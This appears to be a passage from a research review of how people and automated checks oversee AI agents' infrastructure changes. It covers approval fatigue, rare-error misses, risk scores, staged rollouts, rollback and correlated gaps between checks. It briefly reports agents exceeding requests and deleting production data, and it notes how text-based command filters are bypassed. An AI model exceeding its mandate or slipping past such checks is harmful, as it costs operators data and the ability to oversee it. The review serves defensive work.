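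The groups are also provisional. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and a language model labelled the changes. Their main check of its labels included only three changes that were actually destructive, so they treat the column on destructive changes as tentative. The low merge rate for upgrades may be a poor measure of their quality. The researchers closely read ten refused upgrades by silent agents and found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three.

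In a separate comparison, researchers matched 2,645 pairs of Terraform pull requests for AWS, each with one by an agent and one by a person from the same repository and period. They searched them for six design weaknesses, including oversized servers and excessive logging. Agents introduced at least one weakness in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3%. For pull requests that created new infrastructure, the rate was roughly 40% for both. The most common weakness was keeping Terraform's state file on a local disk instead of in shared storage.

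This is decent evidence that agents are no more wasteful or untidy than the people they work with. It is weak evidence about outages, since the six weaknesses concern efficiency and upkeep, and a quarter of the confirmed examples came with a stated reason. When maintainers merged both pull requests in a pair, the rates were still 8.9% for agents and 8.8% for people. Reviewers accepted these weaknesses even though most were visible in the files, perhaps because they didn't notice them or didn't mind.

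### An experiment on operators

A direct test would plant wrong changes among the requests that engineers who run live services already handle in their own approval tools. The engineers would know that tests take place but not when. If they approved a planted change, the system would block it before it reached real infrastructure.

The planted changes should come from mistakes that agents have made, such as choosing the wrong database, doing more than the user asked, or making a harmless-looking edit that deletes something. The company would assign each request at random to one of several displays. One might show only the command, another the edited lines and the plan, and a third the plan with facts from the cloud provider about what the resource holds and who is using it. Some of the same changes should appear under an engineer's name, to test whether reviewers catch more mistakes when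 they think a person made them.

For each kind of fault, the researchers would count how many changes the engineers stopped, how many sound changes they refused and how long they took. They should also ask why an engineer refused a change, because someone who rejects a dangerous deletion only because of a badly chosen label hasn't detected the danger. Hossain and colleagues want a further test with deliberately wrong summaries. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security analysts, proposes comparing senior and junior staff under time pressure, which would suit on-call engineers too.

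The experiment would need about 93 planted changes for each display to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%. If one request in 50 contained a planted change, each display would need about 4,650 requests, and more in practice because one engineer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Separate results for four kinds of fault would take four times as many requests.

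AWS and Microsoft could collect that many across their customers. Microsoft recommends weeks of supervised use before a team lets Azure SRE Agent act alone, and it could plant a few mistakes during that period.

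## What volume and rare errors do to reviewers

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers judged 12 of an agent's requests in about 20 minutes, and half were harmful. An engineer who supervises agents may get hundreds of requests a day and go a week without seeing a harmful one. The engineer could catch a smaller share of harmful requests than volunteers do in short experiments, because people get used to repeated warnings, defer to machines, and overlook things that seldom appear. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

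### Getting used to the prompt

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they look like familiar boilerplate. An approval prompt that was harmless the last 200 times becomes familiar in the same way.

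Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company ran, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

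Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, stopping 45% of harmful requests even with the least informative prompt. But they only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were working on a coding task that each prompt interrupted. An engineer trying to end an outage is in a position more like the testers'.

One reason to discount the 13.6% is that the testers had no data of their own to lose. Another is that Anthropic published the result in support of a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. The earlier prompts also may not have caused the fall from 17% to 5%, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

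Reviewers of pull requests also seem to change over several months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub, using 11,429 reviews. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half:

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

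The approval rates are low because many reviews only comment on the code. Comments on specific lines also fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Yu and colleagues think the longer delay reflects a growing queue, and that reviewers spend less time on each change once they get to it.

In the same repositories, the approval rate for agents' code rose while the rate for people's code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. The researchers therefore favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved. Their argument from comments is weaker than they suggest, because reviewers write fewer comments both when they pay less attention and when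 there is less to criticise.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can lead a person to accept even a machine's first recommendation, because the machine seems more likely to be right than they are. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this bias with simulated flying tasks and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

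Both errors have already appeared in work with AI tools. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review mostly looked at the code it had flagged, which is how omission errors arise. The Amazon engineer who acted on advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated wiki made something like a commission error.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argue that attention is the common factor, because both experts and beginners check a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention. So a company can't assume that its most senior engineers are immune, especially during an incident, when they are also answering messages and watching several graphs.

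The bias may also undermine efforts to help reviewers. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary of an action's consequences could cause the deference it is meant to prevent. Their summaries were always correct, so the 75.8% detection rate achieved with them doesn't show how participants would do with wrong ones.

### Errors that seldom appear

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

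Professionals are affected too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, half of them with cancer. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. Harder cases can't explain the difference, because the images were identical.

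One cause is that people become less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people decide faster that nothing is there, look at fewer of the objects in each image, and make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. In some experiments, people also miss some targets because they get so used to pressing the "nothing here" key that they press it before they have finished looking. An engineer who types "y" to every prompt could easily do the same.

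How rare each kind of target is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Infrastructure mistakes probably follow a similar pattern. Even if one change in 100 is wrong, most of the wrong ones may be bad settings or missing permissions, while a rename that destroys a database may come up once in several thousand changes, so a reviewer who is good at catching mistakes could still miss it.

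Searching an X-ray is different from reading a command, so these numbers don't transfer directly. The fourfold rise can't apply to Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt, because participants who used it already missed 55% of harmful requests, and four times that would exceed 100%. Anthropic's experiment is closer to the work of reviewing commands, but it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of habituation, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts had also gone 50 prompts without seeing a dangerous one.

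### Alerts are not approvals

The term "alert fatigue" comes from settings where machines warn people about possible problems. Doctors override many of the drug interaction warnings they get from hospital software. Analysts in security operations centres, who watch company networks for attacks, spend much of their time on false alarms. In cloud operations, one failed component can set off an "alert storm", in which every service that depends on it raises its own alert.

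Like these warnings, approval prompts are frequent and mostly harmless. But an alert normally appears because a measurement or rule indicates a possible problem, while many agents ask for approval of every command of a certain type, suspicious or not. The engineer can therefore infer little from the prompt about whether the command is dangerous.

An attack continues when an analyst ignores a real alert, whereas an agent whose approval prompt is ignored waits and changes nothing. Waiting is safe unless a service is down. The danger is that the engineer will approve too easily, and they have a reason to, because the agent's work stops until they answer.

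A doctor who overrides a drug warning chose the drug and has usually seen the patient, so the override may be well founded, but an engineer who approves an agent's command didn't write it and may not know why the agent proposed it. Approvals also lack a technical remedy that works for alert storms. Software can group a hundred alerts with a common cause into one, but a hundred proposed commands may each do something different.

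For these reasons, override rates from hospitals and false alarm rates from security centres are poor estimates of how carefully engineers review an agent's requests.

### What users of agents do

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later article gives 97%. It also reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

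Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users fully auto-approved Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

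That may be right, but there are other explanations. Users who approve every action manually can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on the increase in interruptions, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

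Watching an agent and interrupting it when it makes a mistake works well for coding, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It works less well for infrastructure, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said they did this, and the difference could easily be due to chance. How carefully a developer reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review actions.

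Knowing the risks does not seem to make developers review more carefully either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. All of this is self-reported, and developers may differ in what they count as close review, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness in a survey.

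Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at what happens when supervision fails. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted or overwritten data, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a good decision. (Some reports involved both.)

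The second group would be hard to fix by asking users to concentrate. One prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Even a careful reader would have had to open the file to know what they were approving.

Zhong and colleagues' counts can't show how often approval works. When a user refuses a harmful command, nothing goes wrong and nobody files a report, so the reports include approval's failures but almost none of its successes.

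### Why 93% doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic argues that such high approval rates suggest many users click without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because it depends on how many requests deserved approval. If *e* is the share of requests that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate, the share that a reviewer approves is

1 − *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

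Three invented reviewers could all approve 93% of requests:

| | Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests stopped | Sound requests refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Stops nearly half of the errors | 1% | 45% | 6.6% | 93% |
| Refuses at random | 1% | 7% | 7% | 93% |

The first reviewer is perfect, and the third does no better than chance. If one request in 100 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so an approval rate of 93% would mean that reviewers were refusing too many requests.

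Reviewers can also be both quick and careful. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* based their decisions on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. A reviewer who approves test runs at a glance but studies every deletion would have a very high approval rate and might miss little of importance.

Testers' responses to Anthropic's planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than its approval rates, because the testers clearly should have refused those commands.

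### When one change in 100 is wrong

Rare errors also make refusals unreliable. Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 requests, of which 100 are wrong, and its reviewers see a short description of each action. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with that kind of prompt stopped 45% of wrong requests and refused 8.3% of sound ones. At those rates, the team's reviewers would stop 45 wrong requests and refuse about 822 sound ones. This assumes that the rates hold when one request in 100 is wrong, rather than one in two as in the study.

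| | Requests | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 822 | 9,078 |
| Total | 10,000 | 867 | 9,133 |

Only 45 of the 867 refusals, about 5%, stop a wrong change. In the experiment, with the same reviewers and the same rates, the figure would be 84% because half of the requests were harmful.

A reviewer in this team who refuses a request will therefore learn, about 19 times out of 20, that the change was fine and a colleague was delayed unnecessarily. The natural response is to refuse less often. Suppose the reviewers relax until they refuse only 1% of sound requests but stop only 20% of wrong ones. Of their 119 refusals, 20 (17%) are now right, but 80 wrong changes get through instead of 55. This still looks like progress to the team, because there are far fewer unnecessary delays and each refusal is more likely to be justified.

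The same shift appears in searches for rare targets. Reviewers can make it without being lazy, and it may even be sensible for changes that are easy to undo. It is a bad tradeoff if one of the extra 25 deletes a database that has no backup.

### Three hours of reading

A team could ask for more careful reading, but that takes time. Participants who saw the full log of an agent's actions took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision. At that speed, an engineer with 300 requests a day would spend about 3.2 hours on them:

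300 × 38.6 seconds = 11,580 seconds.

The true total would probably be longer, because a median doesn't reflect the few difficult requests that can take several minutes each. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to return to other work after each interruption.

The next table compares this with the short description, again assuming that the experiment's rates hold and that one request in 100 is wrong.

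| For 300 requests, three of them wrong | Short description | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Time per day | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Wrong changes stopped | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Sound changes refused | 25 | 37 |

Reviewing the full log takes engineers nearly two more hours a day and stops about two more wrong changes every three days, or almost three hours for each additional wrong change stopped. They also refuse 12 more sound changes a day.

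Engineers are unlikely to keep up this pace. After only 12 decisions, participants who saw the full log rated their workload at 44.3 on average, compared with 27.3 for the short description. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and Google's engineers predict the same.

### Would fewer, better requests restore attention?

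People who favour human approval can reply that the problem is bad approval prompts. If an agent asked for approval ten times a day instead of 300, and showed clearly what each change would do, an engineer could consider every request properly.

Some evidence supports asking people to review less often and giving them more to consider each time. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans appear less often, and each covers a whole piece of work. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the comparison doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of interfaces provides firmer support for better presentation.

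Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, less often approved destructive commands or changes to infrastructure and production settings without close review. A diff gives the reader something specific to check, unlike a bare command. A Terraform plan could serve the same purpose, as long as the engineer sees it when approving the change.

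The evidence that fewer prompts help is weaker. Yan compared people who were asked to approve each of an agent's 18 actions with others who were asked about only ten, because a model had already allowed the eight it considered safe. All seven of the agent's excess actions were among the ten, so a much larger share of the second group's requests deserved refusal. That group still approved 46.1% of the excess actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The people who had set their own rules saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved an even larger share of the excess actions they were asked about.

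Cutting the number of prompts by roughly 40% didn't make people more careful. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, and people who see just 18 prompts have little time to tire of them. The study is better evidence that people willingly approve things they never asked for than that fatigue doesn't matter. A trial lasting several weeks, with hundreds of prompts in one group and a handful in the other, would be a fairer test of fatigue.

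Another way to ask less often is to let an agent finish its work and have a person review the changes before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's edits and deletions until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the change looked consistent with the task, so the user would have had to spot it in the final review. Changes to cloud resources are harder to hold back, since the provider carries them out immediately.

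Reducing the number of prompts also doesn't solve the problem of rare errors unless the remaining prompts contain a larger share of mistakes. If half of the requests were hidden at random, the engineer would have half the work, but one in 100 of the changes they reviewed would still be wrong. Laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms.

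Planting mistakes to measure reviewers could also help keep them alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in known ones and gave feedback after each. The benefit was greatest for the kinds of target that people had seen most often in the tests, so reviewers tested only with open firewall rules might improve mainly at spotting those. In the breast-screening study, however, adding test cases resulted in no more cancers found than having two people read each scan.

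Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotation, and recommends that companies not let anyone who benefits when an agent's work is approved oversee that agent. The proposals are sensible, but neither paper tested whether they raise the detection rate.

A good filter could do more than any of these. Suppose automatic rules let 270 of the day's 300 requests through without a prompt, and all three wrong changes are among the 30 that remain. The engineer needs about 20 minutes to read them at 38.6 seconds each, and one in ten is now wrong. But if the rules let one of the three wrong changes through, the engineer can stop at most two, even with perfect attention to the remaining 30. That is no better than the average result with the full log and all 300 requests.

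## What automated checks and staged rollouts can catch

Bounded autonomy relies on software to do much of what approvers do now. An automated check applies the same rules to the three-hundredth request of the day as to the first, but it covers only the problems people designed it to detect.

Suppose the firewall rule for the shop's orders database admits every server on the private network, `10.0.0.0/16`. An engineer asks an agent to admit only the web servers, whose addresses are in `10.0.1.0/24`, and the agent does exactly that. Nobody remembers that a server at `10.0.7.20` reads the database at 2 a.m. every night to produce the sales report. The new rule blocks that server from connecting.

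### Before the change takes effect

Permissions can't stop this change, because the agent needs permission to edit the firewall rule to do what the engineer asked. They can stop the agent from doing other things, such as deleting the database. The cloud provider enforces them, so how the agent words its request doesn't matter.

Filters that read an agent's commands are weaker. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of misused files, and in 52 of them a filter had judged a command by its text rather than its effect. For example, a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, doesn't block `os.remove`, which does the same thing from Python. Tight limits can also lead users to remove them. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, an area with access to few files, and offer to rerun failed commands outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch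 the sandbox off.

A policy check on the plan examines effects instead of commands. This one, written for the open-source rule checker Open Policy Agent, blocks any Terraform plan that would destroy a database:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be destroyed", [r.address])
}
```

The rule would have stopped the renamed database, however harmless the edit looked. It would also stop every deliberate deletion, so somebody has to be able to grant exceptions. It would not stop a plan to destroy one of AWS's Aurora database clusters, because they are a different type of resource, `aws_rds_cluster`.

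The firewall change also passes, because a typical policy forbids opening a database to the internet, and the new rule allows fewer addresses than the old one.

Next, the team might try the change in a copy of the system. The web servers connect and test orders go through, but the trial succeeds only because nobody copied the reporting server. Larger companies have the same trouble. Before an outage in February 2026, Cloudflare tested the faulty code in a staging environment, but the mock data there wasn't good enough to expose the fault (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

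Formal analysis of the network is more likely to catch this problem. Batfish, an open-source tool, uses router and firewall configurations to work out how each device would handle any possible packet, without sending any. An engineer can use it to find the connections that worked before a change and would fail afterwards. Here the result covers 65,280 addresses, most of them unused, but matching it against a list of running servers would leave a handful, including `10.0.7.20`. Someone still has to recognise that this server needs the database. A week of connection logs would help by showing that it connects to the database every night.

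A single detection rate wouldn't mean much for a tool like this. If a rule states that the reporting server must reach the database, the analysis will find any change to the modelled configuration that breaks the rule. But it can't check a requirement that nobody has written as a rule, and it can be wrong about a real device that behaves differently from the model.

### Staged rollout at Microsoft

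Once a change is live, its effects can reveal faults nobody predicted. The best measurements come from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a system called Gandalf monitors updates as they spread. Updates pass through two test environments and a pilot, then reach production region by region (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Gandalf*, 2020). Gandalf collects crashes, failed requests and other faults, and compares when and where they occurred with when and where updates were installed. It discounts faults that began before an update. If an update seems to have caused serious faults, Gandalf stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the responsible team.

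A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' servers. About one alarm in 13 was false. Microsoft reports 100% detection for these updates, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, though smaller faults may have got through.

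Among more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It caught 37 of the 39 known faulty deployments, or 95%. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, which looks like the share of all deployments without a missed fault. By either measure, Gandalf did far better than the reviewers in any of the experiments on approval. It also wrongly rejected only two of roughly 1,160 sound deployments, or about 0.2%, while the volunteers who judged an agent's requests wrongly rejected 8% to 14% of the sound ones.

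In one case, Gandalf stopped an update in an early test region, but the team responsible for the update insisted that the faults there were unrelated, and the release manager let it continue. After Gandalf stopped it again in the pilot regions, the team investigated properly and found that the update had caused the faults.

These results depend on conditions that many infrastructure changes don't meet. Azure has thousands of similar machines, so a faulty update can cause visible failures on a few of them before it reaches the rest. The shop has one orders database, and a new firewall rule applies to all of it at once. Even if the shop had several databases and applied the rule to one at a time, every measurement would look normal until 2 a.m., and perhaps afterwards if nobody monitors the sales report.

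Engineers also have to keep adjusting how much weight Gandalf gives each kind of fault. When Li and colleagues removed the adjustments for newly seen faults, the detection rate fell by 73%.

According to paddo, Amazon takes most of a week to roll out a change everywhere, while the hosting company Vercel uses four stages of six hours each. A fault that takes more than a day to appear would reach all of Vercel's users before anyone saw it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google expect the waits between stages to become a bottleneck as agents make more changes. Shorter waits would let through more faults that are slow to appear, and running more rollouts at once would make it harder to tell which one caused a fault.

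### Holding back the riskiest changes

Some companies try to predict which changes will cause trouble. Meta gives each code change a risk score, originally from facts such as how many files it touches and how much experience the author has with them. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested the score on past changes that had caused severe incidents. They also trained language models to read the change itself:

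| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the original score | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

The score is clearly better than holding back 10% of changes at random, which would catch about 10% of incidents, but it still misses many incidents when used as the only safeguard. Meta has since improved it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the score catches 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes.

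If errors are rare, most flagged changes will still be sound, as with the changes reviewers refuse. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, only one flagged change in 167 would cause one at those rates. The score is therefore a poor reason to reject a change but a decent guide to where reviewers should spend their time.

Amazon's Prime Video reports a much more accurate model. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), it caught 78.8% of risky changes in data from 2024, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, which partly explains why its flags are more often right. The 92.6% figure would fall at a company where bad changes are rarer. Both companies' scores are for changes to program code, so they don't show how well a model would rate a firewall rule or a database command.

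### A second model as reviewer

A language model can also screen changes to determine which ones need human review, as Meta's RADAR system does. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 code changes, and that 331,720 of them had gone into the codebase.

RADAR applies three layers of checks to most changes written by AI. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code and sources without a good record. The risk score then removes the riskier changes, typically leaving the safest 20% or 50%. Finally, a language model must classify every part of the change as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. A change that shows any sign of risk goes to a person. Approved changes wait for a set time so that a person can still reject them.

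Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. The comparison is unfair because RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. On the 2024 figures, the safer half of Meta's changes caused 15.4% of incidents and the riskier half 84.6%, so the risk score alone could make RADAR's changes look five or six times as safe. The rest of the gap may come from the language model or from the fixed rules.

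Experts also examined every incident that RADAR let through. They apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, although the paper mentions this only in an ambiguous footnote.

There is much less evidence on ordinary operational mistakes. In Yan's experiment, the model that screened an agent's actions did better than the people. It held back every excess action, but also three necessary ones. This was only one short scenario, however, and none of the actions involved a server.

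A second model is also limited by the information it is given. If it had only the PocketOS agent's request, it might block the deletion because nobody had asked for one, but to assess the damage it would need the same label from the provider that a human approver would need.

### Undo and retry

Stratus, the operations agent that did well in the SREGym tests, has built-in rollback. It records the state of the system before changing anything, then runs up to 20 commands. Afterwards it checks whether a severity score, a weighted count of alerts and other signs of trouble, has risen since the start. If it has, Stratus undoes all the changes and tries another plan. Otherwise it keeps them.

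The severity score may get worse during a repair. A repair that takes it from 12 to 18 and then down to 9 is kept, while one that takes it from 15 to 24 and then to 30 is undone, returning the score to 15.

Using GPT-4o, Stratus repaired nine of 13 simulated faults when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It repaired two when it could try only one plan, and three when it could retry but not undo, which suggests that failed attempts left the system harder to fix. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap is large. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, reports that Stratus succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks.

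The method works only if the undo is exact. Stratus therefore blocks any action it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent change the system at a time. A company running many agents would have to make sure that undoing one agent's work didn't undo another's, a problem that *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) treats as unsolved.

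The severity score has gaps of its own. If it doesn't include the sales report, Stratus would keep the new firewall rule.

The same review covers agents already in production. One of them, DualLane, was 96.5% accurate in offline tests, but after more than a year of use it had a 7.1% rate of errors caused by the agent itself. According to the review, every such production result comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. The same caution applies to Microsoft's figures for Gandalf and Meta's for its risk score.

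### What no rollback mends

The firewall change is easy to repair. Once somebody notices the missing report, an engineer can restore the old rule and run the report again. Other changes cause damage that restoring a setting can't undo.

Deleted data can be restored only if a copy exists somewhere the deletion didn't reach. In the earlier example, an agent cut a database's backup period from 30 days to seven. Changing the setting back to 30 doesn't restore the backups AWS deleted in the meantime. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered from an agent's mistake, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took a lot of work to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report bad losses than trivial ones, so mistakes are probably permanent less often than these figures suggest.

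Replacing a leaked password doesn't take back whatever somebody copied while it was valid. A sent email or payment needs a second one to correct it, which *Tracking State Footprints* calls a compensation action. One agent task may edit files, insert database rows and call an outside web service, so undoing it may take both restored copies and compensation actions. A team has to prepare these before the agent starts. It also has to add any switch for turning off a new feature beforehand, because, as paddo points out, adding one during an outage requires the kind of deployment the team is trying to avoid.

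Faults that appear late are hard to trace and reverse. Gandalf caught one network update in a test region even though the crashes began 24 hours after the update. Another faulty update deleted an important folder on Azure machines without causing immediate problems. Customers' own system updates later failed when they tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the faults to the customers' updates. Rolling those back would not have restored the folder.

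### When two checks miss the same fault

With several layers, it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. Suppose a reviewer misses 55% of wrong changes, as volunteers with the shortest approval prompt did, and an automatic check misses 20%, close to the rate for Prime Video's model. Multiplying gives

0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11,

so only 11% of wrong changes would get past both. This is right only if the two make their mistakes independently, meaning that the check is no more likely to miss a change that the reviewer missed than one the reviewer caught. In general, the share that gets past both is the reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the check's miss rate *on the changes the reviewer missed*. Depending on that second number, the total could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

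Independence is unlikely, because some faults are hard for everyone. In this invented example, half of 100 wrong changes are visible in the edited file, and the other half depend on live conditions:

| Kind of fault | Wrong changes | Reviewer misses | Check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the file | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Depends on live conditions | 50 | 45 | 19 | 17.1 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 20 | 17.3 |

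Within each row the errors are independent, but 17.3% of wrong changes get through instead of 11%. Almost all of the changes that get through depend on live conditions, about which both the reviewer and the check had limited information.

A language model that is wrong about how a setting works can write an error into a change and then approve it when reviewing the change. For this reason, Google's engineers want to use isolated agents for writing and reviewing, though isolation helps less if both agents run on the same model. Human reviewers may also read less carefully when they see that every automated check has passed, and would then miss more of the faults that the checks missed.

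The dependence between checks can also help a team. If a policy check tends to miss faults that depend on live traffic, and a staged rollout catches most of those, fewer than 11% of faults could get past both. A second check that uses different information is therefore more useful than a slightly better version of the first. For the firewall change, a week of connection logs would help more than having a third model read the same file.

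### Outages caused by automation

Automation caused or spread some of the largest recent outages. The AWS failure of October 2025 began when two copies of a program overwrote each other's DNS records. Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025 both came after its software sent settings to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

Before the outages, Cloudflare already released new programs in stages, starting with its own employees, and could automatically reverse a bad release (Cloudflare, 2026). Configuration changes skipped those stages because speed was useful, for example when security staff needed to block a new attack. After the outages, the company built a tool called Snapstone, which it says applies gradual release, health monitoring and automatic rollback to configuration changes by default. If a program gets a file it can't read, it should now keep using the last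 good one.

The company also turned its engineering standards into written rules, which AI reviewers apply to every code change. One rule bans the shortcut that crashed the program in November. Cloudflare says the rules would have blocked the faulty code behind both outages, but engineers wrote them after seeing those faults, so this doesn't show whether the rules can stop new ones. Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that the work was finished, but didn't say how many bad changes Snapstone or the AI reviewers had stopped.

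The safety work itself caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their blocks of internet addresses, known as prefixes, to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove these by hand on request, and Cloudflare automated the step because it considered it risky. The new program was supposed to fetch only prefixes awaiting deletion, but because of a bug, its request returned every prefix, and it began deleting them one after another. In 50 minutes, about 1,100 prefixes disappeared from the internet, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare.

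Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the outage. Cloudflare had a similar but smaller fault in January, when a router in Miami leaked routes. The company attributes that fault to an error in an automated routing policy.

The February outage also shows why undoing a change may not end the damage. Stopping the program halted the deletions, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, which engineers had to restore separately. Recovery took most of the six hours.

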